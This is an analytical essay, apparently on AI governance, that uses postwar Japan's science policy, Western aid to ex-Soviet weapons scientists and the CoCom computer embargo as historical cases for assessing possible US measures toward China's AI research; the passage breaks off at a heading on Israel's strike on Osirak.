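American occupation policy banned all Japanese research on atomic energy. In October 1945 the physicist Yoshio Nishina asked to use a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments, for research in biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. Occupation officers agreed, but withdrew permission after consulting Washington. His request led to the destruction of all four of Japan's cyclotrons (Low, 2006, *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*). On 24 November American army engineers began dismantling them simultaneously in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto. They dumped the two from Nishina's institute, Riken, in Tokyo Bay.

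American scientists were furious. Researchers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had produced uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, called the destruction of the cyclotrons "wanton and stupid", Time reported. General MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo said the order had come from a higher authority, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945). Low traces the order to the office of General Leslie Groves, the head of the American atomic bomb project. Groves had asked a member of his staff to "secure" the cyclotrons, and someone apparently took this to mean they should be destroyed. The Secretary of War later admitted a mistake, according to RIKEN.

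The suspicion behind the ban had some basis, since Nishina had worked on atomic bomb research from 1940 until June 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. But investigators established that Japan had not built a bomb, and destroying the cyclotrons did not remove what its physicists knew. Low reports that this was the only research programme the occupation stopped by objecting to it. Other Japanese scientists avoided work that might appear to break the rules.

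The embarrassment persuaded the occupation authorities that they needed people who understood physics. They chose Harry Kelly and Gerald Fox, who had worked on radar during the war and had no atomic secrets to give away. Fox left after eight months, but Kelly stayed for four years. His job was to watch Japanese scientists and to help them, and he seems to have put most of his effort into helping. He and Nishina fought to preserve Riken, whose links to dozens of companies made it one of the industrial conglomerates that the occupation was breaking up.

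Kelly could offer a great deal because Japanese science was so isolated. Scientists could not send mail abroad until May 1948 or import Western scientific books until 1949, and they could rarely leave the country. From 1949 several leading physicists went to the United States. Ernest Lawrence, the American inventor of the cyclotron, helped pay for a visit by Seishi Kikuchi, whose cyclotron in Osaka the army engineers had destroyed.

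Kelly also helped to found the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists. The *Act on the Science Council of Japan* (1948) made contributing to Japan's "peaceful revitalization" part of its mission. Many of its members had their own reasons to support this aim. Future Earth's *Concerns Over Autonomy and Independence of Japan’s National Academy* (2023) attributes the Council's commitment to peace to reflection on what scientists had done during the war.

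In 1950 the Science Council of Japan declared that its members would never take part in scientific research for war. It renewed the pledge in 1967, after scientists learned that the army of the United States, Japan's former occupier, had helped to fund a physics conference in Japan. In 2017 it reaffirmed both statements in response to a Defence Ministry programme that offered grants to universities. The 2017 statement did not completely ban such projects, but asked universities to review whether they were ethical and suitable. None of these statements had the force of law, but many universities followed them.

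The public had adopted some of the same attitudes. Low writes that when physicists planned an Institute for Nuclear Study in Tokyo in the 1950s, local residents worried about radiation and the possible military use of its work.

The Council's relationship with the government broke down in 2020, when Yoshihide Suga became the first prime minister to refuse to appoint its nominees, rejecting six. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the Council from a state organisation into a special public corporation. The Council can still advise the government, but the prime minister now appoints auditors and an evaluation committee to check its activities and finances. The Council must also draw up annual plans and assess its own work, and the committee comments on the results, according to Japanese Law Translation.

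Supporters of the law reforming the Science Council of Japan argue that a publicly funded body should be more transparent, as does a Japan News editorial, *Bill to Reform Science Council of Japan* (QOSHE, 2025). Members quoted in *Japan science council reforms threaten autonomy, say members* (Times Higher Education, 2025) warned that the law could undermine their independence. Six former presidents protested after it passed (Japan Press Weekly, 2025).

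The change took effect on 1 October 2026. The Council elected Kazuto Kato, an emeritus professor at the University of Osaka, as its president that day, according to Jiji Press' *Kato Elected Science Council Head on Shift to Public Corporation*. The government had already decided to expand defence-related research at universities and national institutes. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* describes a July 2026 strategy that includes new research bases outside universities by fiscal 2030. The law does not require the Council to support this work, but it will have to decide how to respond under closer government supervision than in 2017.

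### Why restraint lasted after 1945

Restraint lasted where local scientists adopted the new institutions and an outside power guaranteed the country's security. These conditions appeared together, along with total defeat and a common enemy, so their separate effects are hard to judge.

| Condition | Germany after 1919 | West Germany after 1945 | Japan after 1945 | China today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
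| Total defeat and full occupation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local scientists helped to build the new institutions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An outside power guaranteed security | No | Yes, through NATO from 1955 | Yes, through a US treaty from 1952 | No |
| Common enemy with the reforming powers | No | Yes, the Soviet Union | Yes, the Soviet Union | No |

Three historical cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions that all change at once. A sceptic could argue that Japan and West Germany had little need for a large independent military because the United States protected them. On this view, they would have behaved in much the same way without Allied controls on their research, though nobody can test this.

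The best evidence that institutions had an effect of their own is that the Science Council opposed military funding from both its government and its main ally. Japanese companies, over which the Council had little influence, still built warships and fighter aircraft for the country's armed forces. The reform may therefore have done more to keep military research out of universities than to stop Japan from doing it. Japan could soon provide a better test, because the government has tightened its supervision of the Council while the alliance remains in place. If universities now take up military research, the Council's independence probably mattered. The test will be imperfect, because Japan also faces a stronger China than it did in 1967 or 2017.

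None of the four conditions holds between the United States and China. The United States can't guarantee China's security as it did Japan's, because China most wants protection from the United States. Without those conditions, imposed limits would resemble those of Versailles, with terms written by an adversary and no local scientists committed to them. They would also lack the inspectors Versailles had, who could go anywhere in Germany and still missed much of what they were looking for. AI models are easier to hide than gun barrels because they can be copied onto ordinary storage drives.

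Kelly's approach is easier to imagine without an occupation, since anyone can offer scientists money, equipment and foreign colleagues. But Japanese physicists valued these offers because they had so little, while leading Chinese AI researchers have well-funded employers and an international audience. Western governments had leverage closer to Kelly's in the former Soviet Union after 1991, when weapons scientists lost much of their income.

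## Western funding for Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of the scientists who had designed its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons lost their government work or took large pay cuts. That year, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 60,000 weapons experts were at risk. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to states such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea, or to terrorists. The United States and other donors responded by paying weapons scientists and thousands of civilian researchers to do peaceful work in their own countries.

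A few scientists tried to sell their skills abroad. Igor Domaradskij, who had helped run a biological weapons institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, wrote in a memoir that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries that wanted such weapons.

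Scientists could also pass on their knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observed that the danger had increasingly shifted from emigration to training foreigners at home. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. That could mean that Western aid worked, or that the danger was smaller than donors had feared.

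### How the money reached scientists

The largest effort was Cooperative Threat Reduction, usually called Nunn-Lugar after the US senators who championed it, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Congress passed the first Nunn-Lugar law in 1991. According to the Arms Control Association, some of the work helped Russia dismantle weapons and guard dangerous materials, and some created jobs for weapons scientists. Dismantling received far more money. In *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union*, Joseph Biden, then a senator, put funding for the Defense Department's dismantling programme at about $1.35 billion through fiscal 1998. The Energy Department's main programme for scientists had received $114 million.

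Aid also influenced governments. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons they had inherited, and the Stimson Center attributes their decisions to American diplomacy and promises of assistance.

The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow worked directly with scientists. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create it, and it began work in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed research projects, and foreign governments chose which ones to fund. *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2001 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how several American agencies reviewed each proposal. They looked for projects that reduced the risk of weapons spreading to new states or groups and that employed as many senior scientists as possible. According to the audit, Congress had by then provided $227 million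 for the Moscow centre and a similar one in Ukraine.

To receive money through the Center, scientists had to state whether they had weapons experience and choose their speciality from a list that ranged from missile guidance to spreading biological agents. Their institute's director and the responsible ministry then certified the answers. The Center paid scientists tax-free, through their personal bank accounts, which made it harder for an institute to keep the money.

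The US Department of Energy started the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention in 1994 with a more commercial aim. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes how the programme worked. One of the department's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos, proposed a project with a former Soviet institute, and an American company joined and matched the department's contribution in cash, staff time or equipment. The department hoped the project would lead to a product, and that making it would create lasting private-sector jobs for the scientists. Projects included land-mine detectors, needleless injectors and a cheap artificial leg. At least 60% of the people on each project were supposed to have weapons experience from before 1991.

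In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million to former Soviet scientists through a new International Science Foundation. The foundation's first programme gave $500 each to over 26,000 researchers in basic science. Ganguli (2011) calculates in *Saving Soviet Science* that this was about a year's salary. Some scientists she interviewed had earned as little as $7 a month.

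Applicants qualified for the $500 if they had published three papers in leading journals since 1988, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and had worked abroad for no more than three months that year. They also had to sign a statement that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, but nobody checked whether they did. About 2,000 of the top scientists received another $1,000 to share among their research teams. The Foundation paid the first grants four months after announcing them. In the Energy Department's programme, some scientists waited three months to a year to be paid for finished work.

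### What the Soros grants changed

The Foundation's publication rule allowed Ganguli to compare scientists who just qualified for a grant with those who just missed. For example, two physicists might each have published two papers in 1992 and one earlier paper. The one whose earlier paper appeared in 1988 would qualify, while the one whose earlier paper appeared in 1987 would not. They are otherwise very similar, so if many such pairs later differ in the same way, the grant is probably the cause.

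Not everyone who qualified applied, and some of Ganguli's records matched the wrong names. In her data, 26% of the 543 scientists just above the threshold received a grant, compared with 11% of the 386 just below it, so she had to scale up the differences between the two groups to estimate the effect of a grant. From 1998 to 2002, for example, 55.4% of the scientists just above the threshold were still publishing, compared with 49.5% of those just below. Dividing this 5.9-point gap by the 14.8-point difference in grant rates (5.9 / 0.148) gives an effect of about 40 percentage points. Ganguli's full estimate, based on 2,602 scientists, is 41 points.

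| Effect of a $500 grant | All scientists | Outside Moscow | Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published, 1994–97 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.7 (weak evidence) |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | +41 points | +62 points (weak evidence) | −5 points (no clear effect) |
| Emigrated after 1993, among scientists still publishing | −12 points (no clear effect) | +4 points (no clear effect) | −32 points |

Scientists just below the threshold published an average of 1.7 papers between 1994 and 1997, so the grant more than doubled what recipients would likely have published without it. Ganguli estimates that each extra paper cost about $100. The grant kept people in science mainly outside Moscow. In Moscow, where scientists had a better chance of finding other jobs and grants, it had no clear effect on whether they stayed in science. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version of the study,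 confirms that grants raised publications and kept people in science.

The result on emigration is less convincing. The estimated fall of 32 percentage points in Moscow is hard to take literally, because only about 10% of the scientists just below the threshold who kept publishing emigrated. The team grants, by contrast, seem to have raised emigration among team leaders by 5.7 percentage points. Ganguli suspects the money kept their research going long enough for them to find work abroad.

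Her results also cover only basic researchers who published openly. She counts scientists as having left science if they stopped publishing, so a weapons designer who took a secret job in Iran would look the same in her data as one who opened a shop.

### Whether aid kept weapons scientists at home

To test the original fear more directly, Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists in 2002 and 2003 for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say this, but those with Russian grants were not.

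If scientists had only needed money, Russian grants should have helped too, so contact with Western colleagues, or the hope of another Western grant, may have mattered more than the cash. But Western donors may also have picked scientists who already preferred the West. Telling an interviewer that one would consider a job in Iran is also very different from taking one. Ball worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American laboratories that took part in the Initiatives, so her employer had an interest in whether Western funding was found to work.

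To check whom the Initiatives were paying, GAO auditors selected 207 of the programme's 929 projects, by judgment rather than at random, and obtained complete payment records for 97. Of the 6,453 people on those 97 projects, 54% claimed no weapons experience, and they received 40% of the money. About 15% were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Six in ten projects broke the Energy Department's own rule on how many participants should have a weapons background.

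Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes GAO interviewed said the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. This worried GAO, because a programme meant to move Soviet weapons experts into civilian work might be helping their institutes train successors.

The Energy Department replied that GAO's sample was not representative and that most participants across all projects had weapons experience. It also said that American agencies gave little weight to what institute staff told them about weapons work. Three laboratory officials told GAO that Russian law made it illegal even to ask about such work. Some participants may therefore have hidden a weapons background, in which case 54% overstates the share without one. But American officials also mistook people without weapons experience for weapons scientists. One official was confident that a $250,000 project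 employed former biological weapons scientists, until the project's Russian leader told GAO that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work. The department cancelled the project.

The department also claimed to have helped create 2,790 long-term private jobs, almost a third of them part-time. It credited 510 jobs to a project on thorium fuel for nuclear reactors, but more than 400 of them depended on a separate contract with the department. By the time of the audit, no more than 12 people were still doing related work.

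Nobody has established how many scientists would have sold their skills without Western money. GAO acknowledged this problem in Senate testimony, also titled *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and attributed it to Russian limits on access to weapons sites and the difficulty of knowing how aid affects a scientist's motives.

### Whether aid paid for Russian weapons

Critics objected that the aid supported the weapons complex it was meant to shrink. If foreigners pay for a weapons institute's civilian work, the institute or its government can spend more of its own money on weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), an earlier audit of the Initiatives, found that some recipients were still working on Russian weapons of mass destruction and that some projects may have unintentionally passed on information useful for defence. Waller's *Subsidizing Russia's nuclear scientists* (1999) concluded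 that American taxpayers were paying Russians "as they modernize nuclear, chemical and biological weapons".

Of the $63.5 million the programme had spent by June 1998, 63% stayed in the United States, mostly at the national laboratories. The rest went to institutes in the former Soviet Union, where overhead charges, taxes and fees reduced the amount that reached the scientists. GAO could not tell how much they received. Some of the aid therefore went to the institutes and governments that critics were worried about.

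Congress then barred the programme from paying scientists who were still working on chemical or biological weapons or on missiles to deliver them. It also limited the national laboratories to 35% of the funds.

In its 2007 reply to GAO, the Energy Department said that the overwhelming majority of the institutes it supported no longer had any connection with weapons work, and that only one of the institutes GAO had visited was still involved, though GAO counted more. The department also defended the part-time jobs, arguing that what mattered was whether a former weapons scientist had civilian work. This argument does not fully answer the critics, because a scientist with a part-time civilian job can spend the rest of the week on weapons.

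Defenders argue more convincingly that aid frees a government's money only if the government would otherwise have paid the same people. Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999) reported that the Russian government couldn't afford to pay all its scientists and openly sought American help to shrink its military-industrial complex. A grant to an unpaid physicist in the 1990s therefore probably freed very little money for weapons.

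This defence had weakened by 2007. Russia had more than $113 billion in a stabilisation fund, and officials at 14 of the 22 institutes told GAO that staff received their salaries regularly. American grants were therefore more likely to replace money that Moscow could have spent itself.

Grants to individual scientists also did nothing to stop the Russian state from selling technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia as Rogue Proliferator* (2000) argued that Russia was spreading weapons of mass destruction "as a matter of policy" by selling rocket stages, missiles and launch technology. If so, a foreign government could buy the technology without hiring the scientists.

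### How the cooperation ended

Russian officials lost interest in American help as their economy recovered. In September 2006 the deputy head of Russia's atomic energy agency said the country no longer needed the help and found it easier to pay for nuclear security itself. The same month, the United States ended a related programme to create jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities because the agreement behind it had expired. In July 2007 another senior official at the agency told GAO that the Initiatives were no longer relevant, since Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a proliferation risk.

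In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the International Science and Technology Center, which later moved to Kazakhstan. In 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement in its existing form, and the agreement expired in June 2013. Russia and the United States continued some nuclear security work under a narrower arrangement, but Russia ended most of it at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea badly damaged relations with the West. In 2015 Russian prosecutors banned Soros's foundations as a threat to national security.

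Russia had announced its withdrawal from the Center and from Nunn-Lugar by 2012, before the annexation of Crimea, so hostility over Crimea cannot explain the whole retreat. Russian officials had started to say several years earlier that they could manage alone.

The most durable results were physical. Russia's departure from Nunn-Lugar did not bring back the missiles the programme had helped to destroy, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus still have no nuclear weapons of their own.

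A single payment of $500 benefited individual scientists for years, but not indefinitely. In Ganguli's working paper, the difference in publications between grantees and other scientists peaked in 1999–2000 and was no longer statistically clear by 2005–2006.

Foreigners also influenced how Russia managed its science. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had distributed money from the top down in block grants, without fellowships or competitive funding. *Science in the New Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes heavy pressure to change this system, much of it from abroad. But Russian science remained dependent enough on foreign support that Dezhina and Graham (2002), reviewing the first ten years of that support, suggested ways to continue it.

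International ties proved more fragile. CISRus' *Russian Scientists in the USA* (2025) draws on interviews with scientists who emigrated because of Russia's war in Ukraine. All of them, from mathematicians to sociologists, said they left mainly because they feared the isolation of Russian science. Western grants had once helped to relieve that kind of isolation. Many emigrants of the 1990s were willing to take jobs outside academia, but the recent ones did not see themselves working outside science.

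### Why funding needs a poor and willing state

Outside money can keep scientists in civilian work when their own state is too poor to employ them and allows foreigners to pay them. Ganguli's results suggest that the poverty mattered a great deal. A payment of $500 kept scientists in research in the provinces but had no clear effect in Moscow, although Moscow in 1993 was also poor, only less so than the rest of the country.

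The donors needed Russia's consent because they relied on its government at almost every step. Russian ministries certified which scientists had worked on weapons, and customs officers decided whether equipment could enter the country. Russia still refused to provide the résumés of scientists on the Center's projects. American officials also worried about Russian pride. One of them, Harrington, told Government Executive that they had to show professional respect for Russian science and not treat Russia as a Third World country.

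The case is less informative about arms races. Donors mainly wanted to stop weapons knowledge from reaching other countries, rather than to slow Russia's own research. Russia in the 1990s could not afford a race with the United States, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the grants prevented it.

China meets neither condition. It can pay its AI researchers, and its companies compete to hire them. Soros spent about $13 million to give 26,000 scientists roughly a year's salary each. Doing the same for 26,000 AI researchers would cost $2.6 billion, assuming each earns $100,000. Any grants that the United States could afford would be small compared with what Alibaba alone plans to spend on AI, and they would mostly pay for work that Chinese employers could fund themselves. The objection that aid frees money for weapons would therefore be much stronger for China than it was for Russia in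 the 1990s.

Beijing would also have to agree. Russia accepted American money for its weapons scientists when it had few other ways to pay them, and withdrew when it no longer needed the help. China has no comparable need, and its security services would have good reason to treat a foreign offer to its leading AI researchers as an attempt to recruit them. If the United States made such offers without Beijing's permission, China might watch its researchers more closely and publish less of their work.

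Ball and Gerber's survey leaves some room for a more modest approach. If Western grants influenced Russian scientists through contact with foreign colleagues rather than through money, such contact might also influence well-paid researchers in China, though it would still need Beijing's permission.

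## The Cold War embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc

Western governments needed Moscow's consent to pay Soviet scientists, but they only had to agree among themselves to stop selling computers to the Soviet Union. From 1950 to 1994 they coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris. Soviet computing fell well behind American computing during that period, but the arms race continued for most of it.

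### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish its members. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) attributes its early unity to American aid. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was only $1.8 billion. Under US law, countries that sold embargoed goods to the Communist bloc could lose their aid, though Washington never withdrew it on those grounds. The members stayed in CoCom even after the aid had shrunk by the mid-1950s.

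Members kept three lists, for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Computers were on the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military uses. They agreed not to sell some of these products, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to watch how buyers used the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It was down to 118 by July 1958 and had 149 in 1976.

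A company that wanted to sell an embargoed product could ask its government to request an exception. Members' representatives met every week to consider requests, and a single objection could block a sale. In 1977 they approved 836 of 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and most of the others were still pending. The United States objected to 30 of the 31. The embargo was probably stricter than these figures suggest, since companies had little reason to apply for sales they expected to be blocked. Even so, the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up more than half of the 1977 total.

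American policy was sometimes hard for allies to follow. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed his decision the following April, but a French company got the contract.

CoCom also had to keep raising its limits on computers, because a fixed limit would have covered more ordinary machines every year. In July 1984 the members raised the ceiling on "processing data rate", a measure of computing power, by half, to 48 million, according to the news report *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. Some of IBM's 4300 computers fell below the new ceiling, while more powerful machines needed an exception. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* reports that American officials disagreed about whether the limit was a ban. The Defense Department called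 it a "red line", while the Commerce Department said it only triggered closer scrutiny.

In 1991 CoCom's members halved their list of controlled civilian technologies, which allowed sales of minicomputers, personal computers and workstations to the Soviet Union, according to Tech Monitor. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets* reported that some of the most advanced computers remained off limits. CoCom disbanded in March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

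### The decision to copy IBM

The Soviet Union started only slightly behind the West. Its first stored-program computer, the MESM, began operating in 1951, two years after Britain's first. But *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) explains that Soviet officials saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation. American companies were meanwhile selling them to businesses for payrolls, records and other routine work, which brought in far more customers and encouraged the development of better memory, printers and software.

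By the early 1960s Soviet planners wanted computers for record-keeping too. They needed a compatible family of machines, so that a factory or railway yard could move to a larger computer without rewriting its programs. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and poorly suited to the task. Soviet factories probably made no more than 1,000 of them from 1965 to at least 1972. IBM launched its own compatible family, the System/360, at almost the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

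Soviet leaders decided to build their own version of the IBM family of computers, but the date of the decision is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked the decision in about 1964. According to the official history, the decision was made in December 1969, when the Soviet Union and five allies signed an agreement to develop the computers together. Some people involved wanted a Soviet-bloc design out of national pride, but East Germany favoured IBM's design and was already working on a copy. Following IBM also offered access to a vast amount of existing software.

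The result was the Unified System, also known by its Russian initials, ES EVM, and as Ryad ("series"). The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that its designers had copied IBM's instruction set and data format but used different circuits. Engineers apparently tried to copy a Texas Instruments series for the chips in the first Soviet models, and changed the designs when they ran into production problems. An unmodified IBM operating system ran on the East German ES-1040, but a Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020 failed.

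Copying also led Soviet engineers into mistakes. They seem to have tried to use IBM's microcode, the lowest level of a computer's instructions, in the ES-1020, even though its circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's. The CIA thought this might explain why the first machines failed. For the larger ES-1050, the engineers chose 12-layer circuit boards, which Western technical literature had praised, apparently unaware that American designers had lost enthusiasm for them. Adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them.

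### Legal purchases, smuggling and espionage

Much of what the Soviet bloc needed was never secret. Several member countries bought small and medium-sized System/360 machines legally, along with the software and the right to join IBM's main user group. Goodman thought there was no effective way to keep the software from them, because thousands of IBM customers around the world already had it. The CIA concluded that IBM documents, both published and confidential, had helped the bloc's designers more than studying IBM hardware had.

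Hardware also arrived through third countries. France sold semiconductor technology to Poland that American controls would have stopped, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought this technology had probably already helped the Soviets. East Germany's secret trading organisation, Kommerzielle Koordinierung, ran 180 front companies in the West and bought high-technology products despite the embargo. According to Goodman, the Soviets could obtain entire IBM systems illegally if they tried hard enough.

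In 1970 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up Directorate T to collect Western research through officers known as Line X (Oleson, 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). Western governments had little proof of the scale of this effort until 1981, when a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, began photographing documents for French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He supplied 4,000 documents on the programme. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) recounts that President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov that summer, and that the CIA and its NATO counterparts used the material against the KGB.

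One famous story about the American response is doubtful. Thomas Reed, a former member of Reagan's National Security Council, claimed in his 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*, that the CIA had let the KGB obtain software with hidden faults. He wrote that the software later caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline (The Moscow Times, *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*). The columnist William Safire spread the story in a piece that the Taipei Times carried (2004).

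Nobody has produced independent evidence for Reed's story. A book on cybercrime, quoted in an answer on the discussion page *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982*, says that Reed relied on a single document and that no other public account exists. According to The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the region in 1982, agreed that there had been an explosion but blamed poor construction. However, he had his own reasons to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB.

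### How far behind the Soviet Union fell

The delay between a Western advance and its Soviet counterpart gives a rough measure of the gap. The dates below come from Goodman and the CIA.

| Advance | West | Soviet Union or bloc | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | 1949 | 1951 | 2 years |
| Transistors in a leading production model | 1958 | 1964 | 6 years |
| Integrated circuits in a medium-sized computer | 1965 | 1972–73 | 7–8 years |
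| IBM System/360 design in production | 1964–65 | 1972 | 7–8 years |
| IBM System/370 design in production | 1970–71 | About 1979 | 8–9 years |

The gap in numbers was larger. IBM built over 14,000 of its 1400-series computers between 1960 and 1963. The Soviet Union took about 15 years to build perhaps 3,000 of its M-20 and M-220 models, which the military used.

The CIA estimated that the bloc's general-purpose computers were about seven years behind the West's overall in the mid-1970s, and it expected the lag to grow. In 1980 it predicted that the bloc would be using computers in the late 1980s comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of about 15 years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second is a forecast and covers computers in use rather than the newest ones in production.

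### What the embargo caused

Much of the gap came from the Soviet economic system. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by the number of processors it made, so its managers had little reason to care whether customers could use them. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. One agricultural institute in Soviet Central Asia kept an ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated and ran for three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen. More American computers would not have fixed this. China, the target of today's US controls on AI chips, is much less likely to have the same problem because its technology companies compete for customers.

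Soviet leaders imposed some of the isolation themselves. They restricted their scientists' travel, and the bloc's specialists had fewer Western contacts than they could have had. Goodman argues that the Soviet military could have had better computers before 1964 if it had demanded them, but computing was not among its top priorities.

Goodman hardly discusses the embargo, however, so his account may underrate its effect. The embargo probably did the most harm in manufacturing. The CIA reported that Soviet engineers understood IBM's designs but that weak microelectronics held them back. They could get the designs from manuals and user groups, but they could not learn to mass-produce fast, reliable circuits that way. East Germany built better machines than the Soviet Union under the same embargo, and the CIA was confident that East Germany's access to Western technology had helped. This suggests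 that contact with the West was valuable, although it does not show how much of the Soviet Union's isolation CoCom caused.

Copying IBM's designs guaranteed a lag, because the bloc could only copy machines that already existed, and the CIA expected the lag to grow as the bloc tied itself to those designs. But the Ural-10 had done worse, so copying probably gave Soviet users better computers in the 1970s than they would otherwise have had.

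The embargo may have encouraged copying by making it hard to buy Western computers in large numbers. Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* (2010) argues that changes in Western controls led to corresponding changes in Soviet policy in the 1960s. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom unintentionally made the Soviets very good at smuggling and reverse-engineering computers. But Soviet leaders also wanted an independent industry for its own sake. Without CoCom, they would probably have bought more Western machines, which would have narrowed the gap with the West in the computers they used. It is much less clear whether they would also have become better at making computers.

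### Whether the computing gap slowed the arms race

A wider computing gap could have eased the arms race if the United States had felt safe enough to slow down or the Soviet Union had stopped trying to keep up. But US military spending rose sharply in the early 1980s, when the US lead in computing was large. Soviet military spending grew more slowly from the mid-1970s but did not fall until the end of the 1980s, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing until about 1986. The whole Soviet economy was also slowing, so it is hard to attribute the slower growth in military spending to the computing gap.

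The Soviet lag in office computers also did not mean an equal lag in weapons, because the military had first claim on the country's best equipment and much of the computer industry worked on classified projects. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* describes an American panel whose members agreed that the Soviets had come a long way in military technology. One member, Everett, thought the gap had "narrowed significantly" and in some cases disappeared. Another, General Marsh, worried about tight budgets for American military research, which gave him a reason to stress Soviet strength.

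Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, took the West's technological progress very seriously. *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) finds that Ogarkov's writings consistently predicted a revolution in military affairs. He argued that new conventional weapons were changing how wars would be fought and that Soviet forces had to adapt. He lost his post after pressing too aggressively for more military spending.

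In March 1983 Ogarkov, the Soviet Union's top soldier, reportedly told an American visitor, "The Cold War is over, and you have won." The quotation, in RealClearWorld's *Reagan's Cold War Victory a Myth* (2011), comes from a mostly off-the-record conversation and depends on the visitor's word. If the quotation is accurate, Ogarkov believed his country had lost the competition and still wanted to spend more on it, so for him, at least, falling behind was a reason to race harder.

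Top Soviet policymakers only "began to agonize over relative decline" in the early 1980s, according to the political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth, whom Trachtenberg quotes in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, directed investment towards civilian machine-building. He hoped to bring Soviet industry up to Western standards by the 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy*. The computing gap may have helped convince him that the Soviet Union had to rebuild its economy before it could keep up with the West in weapons.

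This is the best argument that the gap helped to end the arms race, and the Soviet Union here resembles the distant follower that gives up in Stafford and Trager's model. But the effect came more than 30 years after the embargo began, and computers were only one part of a much wider economic decline. If central planning caused most of the computing gap, CoCom contributed only a little to even this late effect.

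## Attacks on the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran

CoCom's members withheld advanced equipment from Soviet factories, whereas Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, secretly damaged equipment and, in Israel's case, killed scientists. Iraq responded to a 1981 strike by starting a secret weapons programme. Iran's response to the strikes of 2025 and 2026 is harder to judge, largely because it has shut inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites.

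A nuclear bomb needs plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 809 of the other atoms to reach 3.67%, a typical level for power-station fuel. It removes another 156 to reach 20% and another 23 to reach 60%. Weapons usually use uranium at 90%, which requires removing only 4 more, so a country with uranium at 60% has done almost all the enrichment needed for a bomb.

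### Israel's strike on Osirak

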